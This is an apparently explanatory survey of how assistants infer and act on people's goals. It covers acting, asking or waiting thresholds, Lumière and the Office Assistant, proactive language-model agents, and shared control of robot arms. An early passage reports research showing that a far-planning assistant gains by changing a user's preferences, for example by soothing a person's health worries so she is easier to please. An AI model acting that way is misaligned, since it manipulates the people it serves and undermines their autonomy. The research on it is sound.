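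Carroll and colleagues replace the usual single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same meal can be good according to one θ and bad according to another, and the assistant's actions can change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could come to have. More data about Alice wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the question is which of her preferences should count.

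One apparently sensible answer is to judge each moment by what the person wants at that moment:

total = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the assistant's action, s_t+1 is the next situation, and θ_t is the person's state of mind at the time. But this formula gives the assistant a reason to make Alice easier to please. Suppose it could soothe her worries about her health. On the first day she would rate this at −100, because she still wants to eat well. From then on she would rate each day of guilt-free fast food at +100. If leaving her alone scores 0, soothing her has the higher total from the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always cause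 it.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent an assistant from influencing what people want, since some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, bring immediate rewards. Better goal inference doesn't prevent it either. A program that allows for changing goals would infer, correctly and with high confidence, that Alice now wants fast food, but its posterior wouldn't show that the assistant had caused the change.

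Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. One judges everything by Alice's original preferences, which would hold her to them even if she later had good reasons to change her mind. Another allows only behaviour that every possible version of her would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. That would rule out soothing her worries, but it may leave the assistant unable to do anything when the versions disagree strongly. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will settle such cases, but note that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one.

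## Choosing between acting, asking and waiting

An assistant that has estimated a person's goal still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a kitchen robot estimates that someone is probably laying the table. If it fetches the plates and the person wants them, it saves them 30 seconds. If the person doesn't want them, they spend 90 seconds putting them back. If the robot does nothing, the person neither gains nor loses time.

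Let p be the probability that the person wants the plates, b the benefit of right help and c the cost of wrong help. On average, acting saves

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

Here the threshold is 90 ÷ (30 + 90), or 75%. At 70% the robot should leave the plates alone, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The robot could also ask. Suppose a yes-or-no question costs the person 10 seconds, whatever the answer, and the robot fetches the plates only if they say yes. Asking then saves 30p − 10 seconds on average, which is better than waiting when p is above 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. Acting without asking avoids the 10 seconds but risks a mistake, which costs (1 − p) × 90 on average. That risk is smaller than the cost of the question when p is above 89%. So waiting is best below 33%, asking from 33% to 89%, and acting above that. The table shows the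 average number of seconds saved:

| Probability | Act | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −66 | −4 | 0 |
| 50% | −30 | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 95% | 24 | 18.5 | 0 |

If a question takes time q, the two thresholds are q ÷ b for asking and 1 − q ÷ c for acting. In this example they are equal when q is 22.5 seconds. If a question takes longer than that, asking is never the best choice, and the single threshold of 75% applies again.

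### How the stakes move the thresholds

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Below 33% | 33% to 89% | Above 89% |
| Wrong help costs 12 seconds | Below 29% | Never | Above 29% |
| Wrong help costs 1,000 seconds | Below 33% | 33% to 99% | Above 99% |
| Right help saves 300 seconds | Below 3% | 3% to 89% | Above 89% |
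| A question costs 25 seconds | Below 75% | Never | Above 75% |

If the user can undo a mistake in a few seconds, the robot may as well act on its guess. A larger benefit makes asking worthwhile even when the guess is much less likely to be right, but it doesn't lower the threshold for acting without asking, because asking gets the same benefit.

Irreversible actions push that threshold close to 100%. Suppose an assistant is considering deleting the only copy of a document that took ten hours to write, and asking first takes ten seconds. It should delete the document without asking only if it is more than 99.97% sure the user wants that. Its designers would need many thousands of similar cases to confirm that it is wrong less than once in 3,600 times, so in practice it should ask.

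An assistant that waits can keep watching, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that helping is appropriate. The person's next action will show whether it is, but waiting for that action reduces the possible saving from 30 seconds to 25. Watching first and then helping if appropriate saves 0.8 × 25, or 20 seconds on average, compared with 14 for asking immediately.

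*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, analyzes interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, since the software may act or not, and the user may or may not have the goal. Acting improves the outcome by an amount b when the user has the goal and worsens it by an amount c when they don't. Together, b and c set how probable the goal must be before the software should act. This threshold is higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help is more disruptive, and lower when they are in a hurry and would lose more by not getting help. A bigger screen can also lower the threshold, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover what the user is looking at.

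### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft had been working on this decision since 1993, when its Lumière project began using people's actions and typed questions to infer what they needed from software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which human experts played the part of the software. The experts sat in a separate room, watched the screen of someone using the spreadsheet program Excel, and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The researchers had told the users that an experimental help system was guessing how to help them.

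The experts could work out users' goals, but they were usually unsure, and their wrong guesses did harm. Users often took bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to start their advice with "if you are trying to".

The prototype for Excel estimated which of about 40 problems a user might have, and separately how likely they were to want help at that moment. Its evidence included searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, and undoing a recent action. Older actions counted for less. A small window offered advice when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, which the user could set with a slider in the window. If the user ignored the advice, the window displayed a brief apology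 and closed, and the prototype made no further offer until the problems it ranked as most likely changed.

The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97 in January 1997, was a descendant of this research. Its best-known character was an animated paper clip called Clippit, or Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), the Office team built it with code from Microsoft Bob, an earlier product that had failed quickly, and took some of its motivation from Horvitz's prototype. The two systems differed in important ways:

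| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted separately |
| User's skill | Recorded in a lasting profile | Not considered |
| Unprompted help | When the estimated probability passed the user's threshold | Tips triggered by simple rules |

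The Assistant used its probability models only when the user asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, an account on a personal website, Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried in advance that the rule-based tips would distract people, and that they had wanted windows users didn't have to dismiss. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 because it had become so unpopular.

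Horvitz had an obvious interest in separating the research from the product, but the 1998 paper, written while the Assistant was still new, records that Microsoft had left out the probability-based control of unprompted help. The Assistant's unpopularity is therefore evidence against using simple rules to decide when to interrupt people. It doesn't show whether people would have liked the probability-based version.

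### Horvitz's twelve principles

The 1999 paper blames the problems of such assistants on poor guesses about goals, poor timing, too little attention to costs and benefits, and too few ways for users to guide or correct the help. It offers twelve principles, which in brief are:

1. Automate only what is clearly better than doing the task by hand.
2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goal.
3. Consider the user's attention when timing help.
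4. Weigh the costs and benefits before acting.
5. Ask about important uncertainties, if the answer is worth the bother.
6. Let users start and stop the help directly.
7. Make wrong guesses cheap, for example by letting ignored offers disappear.
8. Do less when less certain.
9. Let users complete or correct the result.
10. Behave politely.
11. Remember recent interactions, so that users can refer back to them.
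12. Keep learning from the user.

Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to use their calendar, based on about 1,000 example messages. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. When it asked a question, it waited for an answer and then withdrew, waiting longer if it had estimated a high probability that the user wanted help.

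LookOut also had to decide when to offer help. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer with longer messages. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with long messages. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, or set the values from which LookOut calculated them. The paper doesn't measure whether these features saved anyone time.

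### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold helps only if the probability compared with it is calibrated, meaning that things given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. An assistant that assumes too high a β can report 99.8% confidence when it is right in only 77% of cases. If the robot fetched plates on that basis, it would expect to save almost 30 seconds each time but would actually save 2.4 seconds, while asking would have saved 13.

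Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply a cost-based threshold to an assistant that uses a language model. They separate the probability that someone needs help from the probability that they would accept it. A programmer may need help with a failing test but not want it in the middle of a delicate edit. The assistant makes an offer when

P(accept) ≥ F ÷ (F + P(need) × M)

An assistant can err by offering help that the user rejects, or by staying silent when the user needs help and would have accepted it. If the second error is twice as bad as the first and the user is 90% likely to need help, the assistant offers it only when the chance of acceptance is at least 36%. If the user is only 10% likely to need help, that threshold rises to 83%. When the estimated chance of acceptance is close to the threshold, the assistant reasons for longer before deciding.

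The researchers trained PRISM, a small model, on 1,800 examples and tested it on 233 recordings of computer activity from ProactiveBench, which covers coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether each offer was needed and likely to be accepted. By that standard, 22.9% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that had taught it, and 50.2% for an earlier model trained for the same task. PRISM offered help on 98.9% of the occasions when it was wanted. Human experts judged 25.9% of its offers unwanted. An assistant with that record would do well to offer to fetch the plates, but would gain almost nothing by fetching them unasked.

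When the assistant considered only whether the user would accept help, 62.5% of its offers were unwanted. When it considered only whether the user needed help, 29.1% were. Using separate probabilities for acceptance and need reduced the figure to 25.2%, and recalibrating those probabilities reduced it to 22.9%.

Calibration mattered even more for the choice of threshold. Fu, Tan and colleagues compared three thresholds using a model with no special training. They measured F1, which combines the share of offers that were wanted with the share of opportunities caught. A fixed threshold of 50% scored 80.7, one calculated from the costs alone scored 46.8, and one that also varied with need scored 70.3. The last two did worse because they depended on inaccurate probabilities. Adjusting the trained model's probabilities reduced the average gap between predicted and actual need from 21.5 percentage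 points to 12.2. An error of that size could still lead an assistant to act when it should have asked.

There is also a discrepancy in the paper. An appendix gives the threshold in the code as

P(need) × M ÷ (F + P(need) × M)

and a note there states that the reported results use this version. It moves in the opposite direction. With M twice F, it requires a 64% chance of acceptance when need is 90% likely, and only 17% when need is 10% likely. The results are therefore better evidence for estimating both probabilities than for the published formula.

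In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a program much smaller than a language model to determine when to act. It links a user's recent actions to the files, applications and web pages involved, then estimates whether to offer help and which of those items are relevant. A language model writes a suggestion only when the program signals that help should be offered. The program takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the language models the researchers tried in the same role took between 40 milliseconds and almost four seconds.

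The program was also better at judging when to help. Given one event that required help and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model. Adding the program raised the F1 scores of all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average. Little of this gain came from timing. When the models made a suggestion at every event, with everything else unchanged, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the list of relevant items with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. The test may understate the value of staying silent, because only about 14% of its events called for no suggestion.

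The program's rankings were good, but its probabilities were poor. The probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 33 percentage points on average, and by a standard measure of squared error they were worse than answering 50% every time. Designers could use such a score to choose the better of two moments, but not in a formula that measures losses in seconds. The researchers used a fixed cut-off of 50%, and the results changed little when they moved it to 40% or 60%.

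### Asking the user or checking the world

An assistant can sometimes resolve its uncertainty without asking the user. A kitchen robot can open the cupboard to check whether there are enough clean plates, and ask the person only which table they are laying. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, call this choice between checking and asking "uncertainty routing".

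One study examined 19,022 steps taken by language-model agents in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of the steps, the relevant information was in the company's records or rules, or could be calculated. The other 10.9% concerned something only the customer could settle, such as which return flight they preferred. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up.

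To tell the two cases apart, their method has a language model propose five interpretations of what the customer wants. For each one, it estimates how likely each possible next action is to be right. It then calculates

uncertainty about the user = H(average of the five estimates) − average H

uncertainty about the world = average H

H is entropy, measured here over the possible next actions.

Suppose a customer asks for "a later flight", and half the interpretations are later that day and half are the next day. If the two readings point with certainty to different bookings, the estimate for each interpretation has zero entropy, but the average is split evenly between two actions and has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). All the uncertainty is about what the user wants, so the agent should ask. Now suppose that every interpretation leaves the agent evenly split between changing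 the ticket and refusing, because the fare may not allow changes. All the uncertainty is then about the world, so the agent should check the fare rules.

The agent asks the customer if the first figure is above 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the world if the second is above 0.20, and acts if neither is. It deals with the customer first because the facts it needs may depend on what they want. The researchers tested this on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with these averages:

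| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Asking the customer only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Checking the world only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Choosing between them | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The full method asked the customer 2.2 questions per task, about as many as the version that could only ask. Its advantage came from adding an average of 4.8 checks. The completion rates are low partly because the agent was a small model. With a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

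The method needs about 30 calls to a language model for each decision, and its thresholds don't transfer well between models. Another model completed 33.3% of tasks with the original thresholds and 37.0% with thresholds chosen for it. The customers were simulated, so they couldn't get tired of questions, and they had already asked for help, so no one was interrupting their work.

### What an interruption costs

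The example put the burden of a question at 10 seconds, but nobody knows the true figure for most situations. The burden includes the time taken to answer and get back to work, as well as irritation, which a clock can't measure. Researchers have measured how unprompted help disrupts programmers, but their figures may not apply to someone cooking or reading email.

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of always-on assistants, identifies a gap between two bodies of research. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously studied the drawbacks of interrupting people but had no assistant that could make much use of the results. The agents built since 2024 are far more capable, but their designers consider only some of the drawbacks, such as false alarms, mental effort, social awkwardness or computing time. The two groups have rarely cited each other.

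Progress now arguably depends mainly on evaluation. A mobile health app can randomly send or withhold a prompt and then measure a short-term result that researchers have validated. For example, it might suggest a walk and count the steps taken in the next half hour. A general assistant has no comparable measure of whether an interruption was worthwhile, so there is no agreed reward for training it to decide when to interrupt. Whether users accept its suggestions is a poor substitute, since the people in the Lumière experiment followed advice that led them away from their task.

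*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) notes other weaknesses in tests of timing, which typically accept only one moment as correct and often use invented conversations. Its own test keeps the content of a contribution fixed and compares the timing with participants' judgements. *FLUID* (2026) gives each piece of help a window that opens at the first sign of need, or when the user has finished speaking, and closes when the help would no longer be useful. Within the window, the score varies with how well timed the help is. These methods measure single interventions, not how repeated interventions over a day feel to the user.

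### How often to ask

On paper, the case for asking is strong. In the plates example, asking is best across more than half the range of probabilities and protects the user from an overconfident assistant. Questions also reduced wasted steps in Ghose and colleagues' cooking simulations and helped Li and colleagues' agents complete more tasks.

But a rule that considers each question separately can lead the robot to ask far too many. Suppose the robot meets 40 situations a day in which it is 40% sure that the person wants something. Each question saves 2 seconds on average, so it asks all 40. The person says no 24 times and saves 80 seconds in total. If each question really takes 13 seconds of the person's time, they lose 40 seconds. The time lost per question may also rise through the day. If the first question takes 10 seconds and each later one takes 2 more than the last, then from the eighth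 question onwards asking is never the best choice, whatever the probability.

Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, recommend studying the cumulative effects of help over long periods. They suggest controls such as interruption budgets, which would make an assistant choose which questions to ask. In the plates example, asking helps most when the robot is 75% sure of its guess, because acting and waiting are then equally good and asking saves 12.5 seconds. A robot with one question left should save it for a case like that, or for one where a mistake would be much more serious, instead of using it when it is 40% sure.

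People disliked the Office Assistant, and users of one robot arm complained of constant interruptions. In both cases the interruptions were often unhelpful as well as frequent, so it is hard to tell how many helpful questions people would tolerate.

Making questions easier to ignore may help more than finding the ideal number. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech assistant for group discussions that can speak up or "raise a hand" and wait for permission. When it raised a hand, participants' average rating of its unintrusiveness rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while their ratings of its timing stayed about the same. The hand-raising session always came second, so participants may have just become used to the assistant, although they also tended to prefer hand-raising when asked to choose. If a signal like this takes 3 seconds of the user's time instead of 10, the robot can offer the plates at any probability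 above 10%, but it should ask before acting until it is almost 97% sure.

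## Sharing control of a robot arm

An assistant that shares a robot arm with its user has to decide, many times a second, how much of the next movement should come from each of them. The usual method, used in the Utah experiment, is policy blending, in which the arm follows a weighted average of the user's input and the assistant's action. The assistant's share, α, rises with its confidence in the goal it has inferred. Suppose the user pushes the joystick fully to the right while the assistant's action is an equally strong move to the left. If α is 0.25, the arm moves right at half speed. At 0.5 it stands still, and above 0.5 it moves left, overriding the user.

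### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, tested how readily a robot should take control. Eight students steered a robot's arm by moving their own, and had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The robot's confidence was

c = max(0, 1 − d ÷ D)

where d is the distance to the object the robot was heading for, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 cm, for example, the robot is 75% confident at 10 cm. With timid help, α rose with confidence up to a ceiling, and the user always kept some control. With aggressive help, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum.

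The robot headed for the right object in half of the trials. In the other half, it headed for whichever object was closest to the hand, which at first was the wrong one. The researchers also made half of the tasks harder by changing the target's position.

| | Robot's guess right | Robot's guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Similar times, opinions split | Timid help faster and preferred |
| Hard task | Aggressive help faster and preferred by everyone | Timid help faster and preferred |

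The average trial took about 28 seconds. A wrong guess added 30 seconds, and trials with aggressive help took 19 seconds longer than those with timid help. The 19-second difference depends on the robot being wrong half the time. With a better predictor, aggressive help might well have been faster, at least on the hard tasks.

Users mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster. But on easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, some chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot make a mistake, users stopped trusting the aggressive mode, and they couldn't tell from the robot's movements whether it had guessed the right object. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who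 the user is.

The formula for c measures how near an object is, not how likely the user is to want it. If someone reaches past a glass for a bottle, the robot will therefore be most confident that they want the glass just as their hand passes it.

### Helping with several goals at once

Blending usually requires the robot to pick one goal, so it gives little help until one stands out. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot help with all the candidate goals together. For each action a, it estimates

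expected cost = Σ P(g) × Q(a, g)

P(g) is the posterior probability of goal g, and Q(a, g) is the cost of taking action a and then reaching g in the best way. The robot moves in the direction that lowers the expected cost.

For example, suppose a canteen and a cup stand 10 cm apart, and the gripper is 13 cm from each. If it moves 2 cm straight ahead, it will be 11.2 cm from both. If it moves 2 cm towards the canteen, it will be 11.0 cm from the canteen and 11.7 cm from the cup. Moving straight ahead leaves a shorter distance on average if the two objects are equally likely to be the user's target, but heading for the canteen is better if the canteen has a probability of 90%. If the gripper is directly between the two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot leaves the steering to the user.

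An exact solution would have to consider how everything the user might do later would change the robot's estimate of the goal, which takes far too much computing. Hindsight optimization avoids this by assuming that the robot will know the true goal immediately after its next action. As a result, the robot never seeks information. Asking a question or pausing to see which way the user pushes would delay the task, with no benefit under the assumption that the robot is about to learn the goal anyway.

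Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because a user who is steering constantly provides evidence, and would probably be annoyed by a robot that opposed them in order to learn more. The argument is weaker when the user lets go of the joystick, because the probabilities then stay the same but the robot keeps moving towards the position with the lowest expected cost.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried hindsight optimization and ordinary blending, using two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimization. When asked how much they would like to use each system, they rated hindsight optimization 4.1 out of 7 on average and blending 4.9. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was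 statistically significant, but there was no sign that people preferred the faster method. One user acknowledged being a little faster with hindsight optimization but disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own.

Joystick recordings help explain the split. Some users who liked the new method let the robot do most of the steering and pushed only to correct it. One never steered along one of the three axes, because the robot was already moving towards every object in that direction. Users who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. One such user's pushes would have opposed the robot's help even if the robot had known the true goal. That user apparently wanted to reach the object in a different way, so better goal inference wouldn't have resolved the conflict.

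A 2018 follow-up by Javdani's group included a feeding task in which people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food. For 69% of the time, the blending method gave no help because its predictor wasn't confident enough. Hindsight optimization can help without that confidence. Full autonomy meant people didn't have to steer, but it didn't take into account which item they wanted.

### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

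In shared control, the robot infers the user's goal while moving the arm the user is steering. If it treats all of the arm's motion as the user's choice, it can count its own movements as evidence that its guess is right.

Suppose one goal is to the left and one is to the right, and the robot assigns the left goal a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each centimetre moved left would add 2 cm to the trip if the user wanted the right goal. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per wasted centimetre, a 1 cm movement left therefore multiplies the odds for the left goal by exp(2), or about 7.4.

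Now the robot moves the arm 1 cm to the left while the user does nothing. If it counts that movement as the user's, the odds for the left rise to 11 to 1, or 92%. After another 1 cm, they are 82 to 1, or 99%. If the robot had started at 60% for the right, it would have reached 99% for the right in the same way.

Pushing against the robot may not help. If the user pushes fully right while α is 0.8 and the robot pulls fully left, the arm still moves left at 60% of full speed. In the time it would take to move 1 cm at full speed, it travels 0.6 cm to the left, which multiplies the odds for the left by exp(1.2), or 3.3. The robot now assigns a higher probability to the wrong goal, even though the user pushed away from it. If α rises with the probability of the goal, the next push will have even less effect.

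This can happen when a program infers the goal from the arm's starting point and current position alone. That shortcut is reasonable for a person moving unaided, but not once a robot is helping. Javdani and colleagues avoid the loop by using only the user's inputs as evidence:

P(inputs | g) = P(u₁ | x₁, g) × P(u₂ | x₂, g) × …

Here u₁ is the user's first input, x₁ is the arm's position at that time, and so on. The robot's movements affect where the arm is when the user pushes, but they don't count as user input. In the example, the probability of the left stays at 60% while the user does nothing. If the user then makes a full push to the right, which changes the odds by the same factor of 7.4, it falls to 17%.

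Confidence can still grow too far. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, point out that hindsight optimization has the same trouble with a change of goal as the mason's robot: the user has to push the new way with as much total effort as they spent on the old one. They suggest letting old evidence fade. With two goals, the calculation becomes

L_new = k × L_old + v

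where L is the logarithm of the odds, v is the evidence from the latest push and k is a number between 0 and 1. If k = 0.8 and each push is worth 2, L never exceeds 10, and four pushes the other way are enough to reverse the robot's guess. The researchers haven't tested the change on users, and it has the same drawback as assuming frequent switches, since a stray push can mislead the robot more easily.

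People also steer differently when a robot helps them, although hindsight optimization assumes they don't. When a user leaves most of the work to the robot and pushes only to correct it, a small push to the right may mean "not so far left" instead of "I want the object on the right". In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), Aronson and Short found that participants noticed changes in the assistance and worked out strategies for dealing with them. In a study in a public space, people managed to pick up a cup even though the assistance directed them towards the wrong goals. Success rates alone can therefore hide how much work users do to get around bad help.

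Aronson and Short also show that some kinds of assistance make certain movements impossible. They analyse a version of hindsight optimization in which the user's input changes the robot's belief but doesn't directly move the arm. In open space, under a simple measure of progress, the arm moves toward the average position of the candidate goals, weighted by their probabilities. If two objects are 20 cm apart and the left one has a probability of 75%, the arm settles between them, 5 cm from the left one. The user can move this target only by changing the probabilities, which Aronson and Short compare to controlling a car's speed with only cruise control.

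With three objects on a table, the target always lies within the triangle they form. A user who wants to reach something outside the triangle can't, whatever commands they give. The 2015 system gave users more control because it penalised the robot for departing from their commands.

### What disabled users wanted

The people in these early studies were students or had experience in robotics, whereas many assistive arms are for people who can't use their own arms. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom couldn't pick up any of the six test objects unaided. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two modes for three weekly sessions. In the manual mode, users controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper. In the automatic mode, they clicked on an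 object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

Afterwards, users rated the effect of the arm on their lives from −3 to 3. The average was 2.19 for the manual group and 2.00 for the automatic group. That gap is too small to show that people preferred manual control, especially since nobody tried both modes. But the automatic mode required much less effort, and the researchers had expected it to be more satisfying. Wrong guesses about the goal can't explain why it wasn't more satisfying, because users told the robot which object they wanted.

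In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim and colleagues reported that the manual group got faster with practice, and that by the end the two modes took about the same time. Users of the automatic mode were less satisfied when they needed more clicks, while satisfaction in the manual group had little to do with clicks or time. People may therefore be more tolerant of their own difficulties than of a machine's. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people prefer manual control when help saves them little time. That fits the 2012 study but not the 2015 grasping study, in which help saved time and users still leaned towards the method that left them more control.

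In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm fed fruit to ten people with limited mobility. The person always chose the food, and the robot always planned the movements. In the low-autonomy version, the person also chose the fork's angle for picking up the food, its angle for bringing the food to their mouth, and when to be fed. In each of the other versions, the robot made one of these three decisions, sometimes with a deliberate error.

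The researchers found no statistically significant preference for more autonomy, either in this group or among eight people who watched videos online. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) says participants in a feeding study tended to prefer the modes that took more effort but gave them more control. If that refers to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work, the preference is a trend at most. Participants said they would accept errors about 30% of the time when the robot picked up food and about 25% of the time when it brought food to their mouths. These limits are generous, but the robot always recovered after one failed try.

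The six people with the most limited mobility rated the system as more useful than the other four did, and gave higher scores on questions about autonomy. One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, but also said, "Every little thing that I can do on my own is very important". These wishes are compatible because the alternative was being fed by someone else, so even a robot that makes most of the decisions can make such a person more independent.

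Without help, able-bodied participants usually just steer the arm themselves. One of the disabled participants, who already used a robot arm without autonomous features, said that picking up and eating a piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes. The average trial in the feeding study took a minute and a half. To save that much time, a user may accept a loss of control that a student in a laboratory would reject.

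None of these studies asked disabled and able-bodied people to choose between the same kinds of help, so their preferences can be compared only roughly. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compared how eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without operated an arm. How people used the arm and how difficult they found the tasks varied by group and by type of control device. Designers who set α using able-bodied volunteers may therefore choose the wrong level of help. But disability alone doesn't determine the right level, since some disabled users want to make more of the decisions than others.

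### Displaying the inferred goal

If users could see which goal the robot had inferred, they could let go when it was right and correct it sooner when it was wrong. Brooks and Szafir (2020) tested this in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* with 27 people who wore headsets that overlaid images on the real scene. One group saw no information about the robot's plans, another saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal, and a third saw the sphere and images of the gripper along its planned path. Everyone used three levels of assistance, with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

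| Display | Share of movement with no user input | Predictability (out of 5) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

Displaying the goal alone made no significant difference. Displaying the path as well made people significantly more willing to let the robot move the arm and made its movements seem more predictable. The difference in usability wasn't statistically significant. Users who know that the robot is heading for the houseplant evidently still can't tell why the arm is swinging away from it, which it may have to do to get around the limits of a joint. The result also fits the joystick recordings from 2015, in which the robot identified the right object but a user wanted to reach it a different way.

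However, letting go isn't always a good sign, because a display could also make people trust a robot that is wrong. The study didn't report how quickly participants caught wrong guesses.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, dispense with the headset and use legible motion instead, so that the arm's path shows whether the robot has inferred, say, a tissue or a nearby cup. Their robot gives each possible movement a score:

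score = λ × (log P(a | g) − log P(a | g′)) − distance left to g

Here g is the goal the robot considers most likely, and g′ is the other goal that best fits movement a. The probabilities come from a Boltzmann model of the user. The first part of the score is high when the movement would make sense for reaching the tissue but not the cup, and λ sets its weight relative to getting closer to the tissue. The robot might therefore approach the tissue from the side farther from the cup.

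The robot's share of control rises as the arm gets closer to the goal, but only when the robot's confidence is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the user's share starts at 80% and can fall to 20%. If the robot is 80% confident and the arm is halfway between the distances at which the robot's share starts and stops rising, the user's share would be 65%.

Twenty people tried the method in a simulation and 15 with a real arm. They understood better what the robot had inferred, and spent less effort steering, than with ordinary shared control. But the robot has the least control when it is far from the object, so users can learn the least from its movements when a mistake would be easiest to correct. It also takes full control when the user releases the joystick. This works well if the user has seen that the guess is right, but not if they let go to think or because their hand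 is tired.

### Preventing accidents without guessing a goal

An assistant can also help without inferring a goal. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a program that intervenes only to prevent accidents. At each step, it predicts where each of about 10,000 possible inputs would take the machine over the next few moments. It discards any that would lead to an accident, then carries out the remaining one that is closest to what the user did, so a safe input passes through almost unchanged. If the user steers at 0.9 and anything above 0.6 would cause a crash, the machine steers at 0.6.

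Twenty people used the program in two simulations. In one they had to keep a two-wheeled robot upright, and in the other they had to keep a racing car on a narrow road. They could otherwise move the robot or car however they liked. In both simulations, the program significantly increased the share of attempts without an accident and the average time before an accident. Participants strongly preferred having the help and reported little frustration.

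These results don't show that people would prefer safety-only help when picking up a mug, because the participants had no task to finish and the researchers compared the program only with no assistance. The program would stop an arm from hitting the table but wouldn't bring the gripper any closer to the mug, so someone who finds steering exhausting would still have to do nearly all of it. Fu and colleagues built an open-ended assistant that offers a compromise. It helps with the goals it infers but returns full control when the user's input fits none of them. Fu and colleagues also argue that a person needs to stay involved because the movements their language model generates often need small corrections.

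Safety-only help can override people too. Broad and colleagues' program predicts accidents on the assumption that the user will keep giving nearly the same input, so it may block someone who means to drive fast towards a bend and brake at the last moment. The researchers also saw participants deliberately test the program's limits, though they were much more cautious without it. Some people might therefore take more risks if they had this help every day.

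For a robot arm, designers would also have to define what counts as an accident. Falling over is always a failure for the balancing robot, but an arm has to touch things to be useful. A rule against hitting objects would protect a glass of water, but it would also stop a user from pushing a bottle out of the way. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant would need to know something about what the user was trying to do.

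## Training assistants to stay uncertain about the goal

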